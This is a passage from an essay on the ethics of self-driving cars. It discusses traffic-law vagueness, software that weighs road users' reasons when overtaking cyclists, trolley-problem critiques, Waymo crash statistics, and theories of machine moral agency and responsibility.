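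The conditions for swerving in Regulation 157 are among the more precise rules, but they can still lead to A or allow C, depending on how engineers read them. A manoeuvre must not "cause a collision", but every manoeuvre has some chance of causing one. If engineers read this as a chance below 5%, they exclude both swerves at the crossing. With a limit of 25%, C passes and B fails, and with 35% both pass. The manoeuvre must also be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users. Both swerves pass if this refers to everyone's risk added together, but fail if it refers to each group separately, because they raise the passenger's risk above zero.

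Broader terms such as "safety" and "risk" are even less clear. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), which examines European, German and British rules, warns that in everyday language both are "empty signifiers", words that each reader can fill with a different meaning. Regulators keep adding broad terms. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), Britain proposed an amendment to Regulation 157 in May 2026 under which a system must not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions.

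Courts can make vague words more definite. Texas requires drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practical", and its highest criminal court has explained that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. An engineer can program exceptions like these, but the ruling is binding only in Texas, and few traffic cases reach an appeal court. Regulators are preparing a guide to the new UN rules that sets explanations and examples beside the legal text, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

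Vague law has advantages too. No legislature can list every emergency, and a word like "reasonable" lets a court condemn behaviour that nobody foresaw. A precise limit of 5% would also tempt manufacturers to design for 4.9%. Regulators should probably set numbers for the few quantities that decide the most cases, such as the limit on moved risk, and leave the rest to a general duty that courts can enforce.

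### Passing a cyclist on an ordinary road

Traffic law and the duty of care conflict far more often in ordinary traffic than in emergencies. Suppose a self-driving car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The other lane is empty, but the car can't pass her with enough room unless it crosses the line. Under the Ford and Stanford principles, the car waits, because no collision is imminent. It could cross the line to pass a double-parked van where the law makes an exception for obstructions, but a moving cyclist is less clearly an obstruction.

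The competent-driver standard doesn't help much. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out that the UN's reference models of such a driver deal with events like a vehicle cutting in, where the same response benefits everyone. They interviewed 18 experts about a car stuck behind a cyclist, with a passenger on the way to an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about following the traffic rule.

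Researchers in the same group at Delft University of Technology have built this flexibility into software. They rely on the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, give scores from 0 to 1 for how well the car's driving satisfies a policymaker, a cyclist and the car's own driver. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist's falls when the car is within 8 metres, and further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds. The driver's falls after 10 seconds close behind the cyclist:

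driver's score = e^(−0.2 × (seconds spent close behind − 10))

If any score drops below 0.7, the software requests a new trajectory from the planner and can reduce the penalty for crossing the line. In a simulation, the car with the ordinary planner stayed behind the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's patience ran out after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

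The supervisor makes the reason for breaking a rule visible, which is an advantage over a planner in which that reason is hidden among a dozen weights. The policymaker's score is e^(−0.2d), where d is how far the car is over the centre line. However, if d is in metres and the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a car in the middle of the oncoming lane scores 0.705, so it could stay there indefinitely without triggering the supervisor. The oncoming driver has no score, and only the controller's ordinary collision avoidance protects her. The researchers acknowledge that the supervisor detects a conflict but does not determine how to resolve it.

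In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) use similar scores to rank four trajectories: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weights for the three people, the small gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last, but small changes in the weights could change which trajectory ranked first. To stop engineers from neglecting anybody, they multiply each trajectory's total score by a balance factor that is highest when the weights are equal. However, for any set of weights, the factor is the same for all four trajectories, so it can't change which one ranks first.

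The closest pass wins, which is worrying because the reason for crossing the line was to give the cyclist room. Legislators can deal with this case more directly. Britain's Highway Code already lets drivers cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist riding at 10 mph or less if the road is clear, and it advises them to leave at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph. The simulated cyclist was riding at 5 km/h (about 3 mph), so under the British rule a car could pass her lawfully and with plenty of room, without its software having to measure anyone's impatience.

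## Should cars be programmed to make moral choices at all?

Many engineers regard crash dilemmas as a distraction because most cars will never face an emergency like the one at the crossing, whereas a rule about overtaking cyclists applies many times a day. Some philosophers agree. Other critics complain that a machine can't hold moral principles and that engineers shouldn't pretend it does. The two complaints are independent, since someone could think that dilemmas matter and still deny that the car makes a moral choice.

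### "Slam on the brakes"

Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, the Alphabet division that ran the self-driving project before it became Waymo. He said in August 2016 that the project's cars had never had to choose between people, and that such a choice would usually mean the engineers had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. If one did arise, he said, the answer would almost always be to "slam on the brakes", because the car has its best information about what is directly ahead and can control braking more precisely than swerving.

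Waymo was still emphasising prevention in 2024. *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) quotes David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, as saying that self-driving removes causes of crashes such as speeding, exhaustion and drink. Margines didn't discuss trolley cases, but he described how Waymo's cars treat animals. The priority with large animals is to avoid injuring people, while for small ones such as chipmunks, the software takes into account that braking or swerving can itself be dangerous. This is a choice between two harms, and the better option may be not to brake.

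David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, went further in August 2026. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports his view that the trolley problem is a myth because a self-driving car could, in theory, always prevent the accident. That claim is too strong, since the Waymo taxi in Miami Beach had already stopped when another car knocked a bicycle into it.

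Chatham's claim about braking is more plausible. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* defends it with physics, arguing that an emergency stop is the best response to every such dilemma a real car could meet. A simple calculation shows where this is likely to be true. Suppose the tyres allow 8 m/s² of braking or sideways acceleration, and the car has to move 2 metres sideways to miss someone.

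| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 9.8 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 19.6 m |

Below about 41 km/h, a car that is too close to stop is also too close to swerve, so it might as well brake. At 100 km/h, there is a stretch of nearly 29 metres in which swerving could miss a person whom braking would hit. This calculation overstates how well swerving works, because it ignores the time the car takes to start turning and the difficulty of regaining control afterwards. Even so, "just brake" looks like good advice for city streets but is much less certain for fast roads.

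### What companies write about dilemmas

Interviews show only what a few people think. Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) looked more broadly in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*. They read 86 business and technical reports from 29 companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California, looking for ethical statements, then checked their findings with a keyword search. They also reviewed 238 academic articles on the ethics of self-driving cars.

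More than half of the academic articles mention the trolley problem. None of the company reports describes such a dilemma, though many state that crashes will still happen. Toyota, for example, wrote that no automated system is likely to prevent them entirely. Nuro came closest to describing a dilemma when it wrote that in an unavoidable collision its delivery vehicle could put the safety of humans and occupied vehicles before its own contents. That priority is easy to promise because Nuro's delivery vehicles carry goods, such as groceries, and no people.

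The companies' silence is weak evidence that they consider dilemmas unimportant. They write these reports for investors, customers and regulators, and they have good reason to avoid a subject on which any answer would upset somebody. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?*, an unsigned blog post, recalls that in 2016 a Mercedes-Benz executive said the company's cars would put their passengers' lives before those of other road users. After a backlash, the company retracted the statement a week later. None of the 29 companies' reports addressed fairness or discrimination either, and few people would conclude that those issues don't matter.

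### What would have to be true for trolley cases to matter?

Martinho and colleagues set out the argument behind most of the academic articles roughly as follows:

1. Self-driving cars ought to save lives.
2. They will still meet some extreme traffic situations.
3. Some of these will require difficult moral decisions.
4. Such decisions resemble the trolley problem.
5. The best way to handle them is some approach x, such as utilitarianism.
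6. Engineers can program x.
7. Therefore they should program cars with x.

Twohig claims that no unavoidable crashes will remain. Chatham needs only the weaker claim that hard decisions are very rare and that braking is almost always the right one. Most philosophers who are sceptical about trolley cases accept that hard decisions will occur but deny that they resemble the trolley problem.

The resemblance between real emergencies and trolley cases matters less than its prominence in the argument suggests. Even if the two are nothing alike, a car still needs some way of handling emergencies, and only the method for choosing one has to change. Whether cars need a rule for distributing harm is therefore a separate question from whether trolley cases can help anyone find a good one.

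The industry usually argues that cars don't need a rule for dilemmas because dilemmas won't happen. Freewheeling replies that people drive perhaps 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so even one dilemma per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. At that rate, a fleet with Waymo's mileage would have had only about a 2% chance of meeting one. A company's truthful report that it has never seen a dilemma therefore tells us very little about how many there would be if every car drove itself. Still, 1,000 is small compared with the million or more people who die on the world's roads each year, so the reply shows that cars need a rule, but not that engineers should spend much time on it.

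The blog post also suggests that dilemmas are more ordinary than people assume. Its writer remembers an icy night on a country road when a rabbit ran out and his father chose to run it over rather than risk a skid. If the rabbit had been a pedestrian, his father would have faced a serious dilemma.

### Can an unrealistic case teach anything?

The philosophers Nyholm and Smids identified three differences between programming a car and deciding what to do in a trolley case in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). First, everyone in a trolley case knows what each option will do, whereas a car has only probabilities. Second, trolley cases leave out who is responsible for the danger and who will answer for the result, but nobody can ignore these questions after a real crash. Third, the person at the trolley switch decides alone and on the spot, while engineers, companies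 and lawmakers decide a car's programming together, long in advance.

Uncertainty is the easiest of these differences to address, because a trolley case can include probabilities, as the crossing example does. That example also covers fault, since its pedestrian stepped out on red. Deciding in advance is a deeper difference. Someone who chooses a rule for a million cars has to consider how people will respond to it, and may reasonably ask which rule gives everyone the lowest risk before anybody knows who will be hurt. A bystander at a switch has no reason to ask either question. One can consistently think that it is wrong for a person to turn the trolley and permissible for a city to adopt a rule under which cars sometimes swerve.

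Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021) criticize the trolley problem more harshly in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*. They think it misdirects ethical thinking towards a puzzle designed to have no solution. They would rather discuss questions such as whether a manufacturer may fit a cheap sensor when a more expensive one would substantially improve the car's decisions. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, likewise argues that many other design choices matter far more morally.

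The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also wants to discuss what he calls mundane situations instead. Martinho and colleagues give crossroads, motorway entrances and crosswalks with poor visibility as examples. Himmelreich finds trolley cases close to inconsistent, because they assume that the car is fully under control even though a crash is unavoidable. Mundane situations are common, and a company decides how its whole fleet will handle them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet overtakes 100 million cyclists a year. If slightly reducing the programmed passing distance saves a second each time but raises the chance of a collision from one in 10 million to three in 10 million, the fleet will hit 30 cyclists a year instead of 10, without any car having faced a dilemma.

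In 2016 Noah Goodall, who had raised the helmet case, proposed that the field replace trolley problems with risk management. Engineers in many industries already estimate how likely and how severe each possible harm is, then decide which risks to reduce and which to accept. This approach suits a planner much better than a choice between certain deaths, and it covers ordinary driving as well as emergencies. But risk managers still need a moral principle. They can estimate how much risk a car transfers from a cyclist to a passenger by moving half a metre left, but they need the principle to decide whether the transfer is fair.

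According to Martinho and colleagues, the philosopher Geoff Keeling defends trolley cases by arguing that people's judgments about these stylised cases can yield new moral principles, which engineers could then use in designing cars. Like a laboratory experiment, a stylised case isolates the factor under study. If two cases differ only in whether the car uses someone as a buffer, and people judge them differently, that difference probably matters to them. Realistic crashes differ in too many ways for anyone to tell which difference affected people's judgments.

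So critics can't dismiss trolley cases just by pointing out that they are unrealistic, a point *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* makes well. They have to name a difference between the cases and real crashes, and explain why it prevents us from applying conclusions about the cases to the crashes. Of the differences listed above, only the one between a single act and a general rule seems large enough, and it affects some conclusions more than others. We can probably still apply the objection to using a person as a buffer, but perhaps not a judgment about how many lives justify turning the trolley.

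One weakness of the defence is that philosophers still disagree about what the trolley cases show. Paulo and Kirchmair, whose 2025 book Hölzer reviews, regard crashes as an inherent part of traffic and want the law to say what cars should do in a dilemma. They think swerving to save a larger group is permissible because it is like turning the trolley. In their counterpart to the case of the man on the bridge, an empty self-driving car with failed brakes is about to hit five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to redirect a small self-driving car, with a passenger inside, into its path. They regard this as impermissible, but concede that no explanation of why the two cases differ has convinced many philosophers. Hölzer replies that this is a poor foundation for a law.

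Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, argues that the same disagreement should probably lead machine ethicists to give less weight to reactions to particular cases and rely more on general principles. They could learn a principle from the difference in people's judgments if it tracked something morally important, but he thinks it probably doesn't. His conclusion seems too sweeping, because people also test general principles by what they imply in particular cases. Trolley cases are probably better at exposing bad principles than at producing good ones. Maximin, for example, loses its appeal once someone works out that it sends a car into four pedestrians to spare one passenger a slightly worse chance of survival.

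### Do lower crash rates matter more?

Many people in the industry would say this debate misses the main moral fact about self-driving cars, which is how many crashes they prevent. Waymo compares its driverless cars with average human drivers on the same kinds of street in the same cities. The table covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Some of the totals are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

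| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash with an injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

These figures are the engineers' best argument. Over this distance, better driving prevented about 55 crashes with a serious injury or death. A perfect rule for dilemmas could have prevented at most the remaining three, and perhaps none of those involved a dilemma. Pedestrians benefited even more than people in general, so there is no sign that Waymo achieved its record by shifting risk onto them. Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because even a well-driven car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

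Waymo made the comparison itself, but others have found a similar pattern. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo had only 64 such crashes in the whole study.

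The figures have several limits. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The cars also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag opens also fell by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anybody is inside. Waymo also raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

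Deaths are the most important gap in the evidence. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) reports that American drivers had 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and Waymo says that distance is too short to show a statistically significant difference. The human average also includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so beating it doesn't show that the car drives as well as a careful person.

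Some writers conclude that talk of dilemmas does harm. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) argues that associating self-driving cars with deadly choices could delay cars that are safer than human drivers. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, thinks slow adoption is already causing deaths that self-driving cars could prevent. The purchase surveys give this worry some support, since fewer people wanted the cars after reading about compulsory crash settings.

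But although a low crash rate is a reason to put cars on the road, engineers still have to decide what the cars should do in the crashes that remain. A hospital with excellent survival rates still needs a fair way to decide who gets the last bed. The argument works only if attention to fairness detracts from safety, and it is hard to see why it would detract much. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects to the comparison for a different reason. It argues that people should plan for a world in which no car kills anyone, instead of for the day when a self-driving car does. Slower streets and better crossings would help achieve that, whether a person or a computer is driving.

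### What kind of moral agent could a car be?

Suppose, then, that a car needs some rule for distributing harm. It doesn't follow that the car itself should reason about morality. In 2006 the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of machine that help to separate these ideas:

- An **ethical-impact agent** is any machine whose effects matter morally, which includes every car.
- An **implicit ethical agent** behaves acceptably because its designers built safe behaviour into it, as with an aircraft's autopilot.
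- An **explicit ethical agent** represents moral considerations in some form and uses them to work out what to do.
- A **full ethical agent** has the consciousness, intentions and free will that we normally attribute to adult humans.

Nobody in this field is trying to build a full ethical agent for the road. A car that always brakes in its lane is an implicit ethical agent. The Munich planner is closer to an explicit one because it calculates each person's risk and compares trajectories using formulas for equality and responsibility, though it can't evaluate the weights its engineers gave it. The two cars may do the same thing at the crossing, but in a situation no designer anticipated, the explicit agent can calculate a response, while the implicit one has only its fixed response. This is the main attraction of explicit agents, but its value depends on how accurate the forecasts used in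 the calculation are.

In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen described ways engineers might build moral behaviour into a machine. In a top-down design, they turn a moral theory or a set of duties into instructions. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from experience or examples, without starting from a theory. A hybrid combines the two. The Stanford controller, with its ranked duties, is top-down, and a network that copies good drivers is bottom-up. EthicAR is a hybrid, since its designers wrote the ethical formula and the software learned by trial and error how to drive within it.

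Top-down designs are easier to inspect, but somebody has to turn words like "harm" into numbers. Bottom-up designs avoid that work but may learn bad habits along with good ones. Hybrid designs can have both problems, as when EthicAR's maximin term counted a very unlikely injury as heavily as a likely one.

### The case against artificial moral agents

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that nobody had given a good reason to build artificial moral agents, meaning machines that can reason about morality. One common reason is that machines which can hurt people need morality to prevent it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that such machines need to be safe, which doesn't require moral reasoning. A lift door, for example, prevents injuries by reopening when it touches somebody. Another reason is that moral machines would earn the public's trust, but they argued that people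 should place that trust in the companies and institutions behind the machine. A third is that machines could reason about morality better than humans do, which assumes that we already know what better moral reasoning would look like. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins concluded that companies should stop developing such machines for sale until someone offers better reasons.

Their point about safety holds for a lift, where making the door gentler for one person doesn't make it more dangerous for another. At the crossing, every option puts somebody at risk, so an instruction to "be safe" doesn't determine what the car should do. The car still doesn't need to reason morally, because engineers could make the decision themselves and program it to brake, but they can't base that decision on safety alone.

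In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) reject artificial moral agents on more philosophical grounds, arguing that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them. In their view, labelling an image "cat" doesn't teach the machine what a cat is, and a concept such as dignity can't be reduced to computation. People who deliberate about ethics draw on history, education and a sense of what a good life involves. None of this is in the car's data, so a car that follows a Kantian rule isn't reasoning as a Kantian would.

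Parts of this argument are doubtful. They write that inputs and outputs in a system based on statistical learning are only correlated, not causally linked. But when researchers altered a driving network's internal prediction of another vehicle's path, the car slowed down or moved away, which looks like a causal link. Philosophers also disagree about whether meaning requires more than the right connections to the world, and a car's sensors do at least connect its internal record of a cyclist to a real cyclist. The recommendations for cars don't depend on settling this.

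They add that a machine with no understanding still needs moral limits. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve and never serves old women. It has no opinion about old women, but people would rightly call the result discrimination. Any machine that acts without waiting for a command can have effects like this, so its designers have to build in restrictions to minimize harm. "Machine ethics is not the ethics of the machine," they write. Some of the same researchers had proposed the Ethical Valence Theory, which ranks road users, and they now present it as one such restriction.

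Their position is sensible, but they are wrong to limit rules for competing claims to safety to abnormal conditions, such as an inevitable collision or a risky manoeuvre. They hold that in regular driving a car can satisfy everyone's claim at once. Yet a car between a lorry and a cyclist changes both its passengers' risk and the cyclist's with every small movement of the wheel. Although no claim goes completely unmet, many times a day the car makes one person slightly safer by making another slightly less safe.

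This is also the best reply to anyone who wants to keep ethics out of the software. If engineers leave out every moral term, the planner will still distribute risk, according to comfort, progress and distance from obstacles, and the people who lose by this will be just as badly hurt. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, told Berk that the trade-off between safety and speed affects 99% of the moral questions about these cars. Berk also quotes the analyst Sam Abuelsamid, who pointed out in 2024 that no regulation stopped a company from programming its cars to favour others in the same fleet in a conflict. Such a rule would be plainly unfair, though it would look like an ordinary engineering parameter.

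### Who answers for the choice?

If the car isn't a moral agent, it can't be to blame, so responsibility has to lie with people. Martinho and colleagues describe the worry that nobody will end up responsible. Hundreds of people contribute to a car's behaviour, and each can truthfully say that someone else made the decisive contribution. To prevent this, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control, which the Delft software draws on, requires every system to have at least one person who understands what it can really do and accepts moral responsibility for its actions.

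The Tempe crash shows how easily responsibility can fall on a car's operator instead of the people who decided how the car would behave. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the test car's operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was certainly at fault for not watching the road. But she hadn't chosen the one-second delay before braking, and those who had chosen it had months to consider its effects.

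In the reports that Martinho and colleagues examined, AutoX allowed its remote operators to correct or overwrite the software's decisions, whereas Mercedes-Benz and Intel left the final decision to the vehicle. This difference matters when a car is stuck behind a lorry, but in a two-second emergency no remote operator could understand the scene in time, so the people who programmed and approved the response have in effect already made the decision.

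Holstein and colleagues would share responsibility among lawmakers, researchers, manufacturers and the public. All of them influence the car, but a victim's family needs one party to answer their questions. The manufacturer, or the operating company where it controls the software, is the natural choice because it knows the most about how the car behaves in tests and can change the software or keep the car off the road. If a regulator has set a rule, such as a limit on moved risk, the regulator should answer for the rule and the company for whether the car follows it. A passenger who set an ethical knob to favour herself would also bear part of the responsibility.

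Learned systems make it harder to blame an individual, because no engineer wrote the line of code that sent the car towards a cyclist, but they don't excuse the company. Somebody chose the driving examples and the size of each penalty, including the one in EthicAR that treats hitting a pedestrian as no worse than leaving the road. Somebody also reviewed the test results and approved the release. If a company recorded who made each of these decisions and why, investigators would have somewhere to start after a crash.
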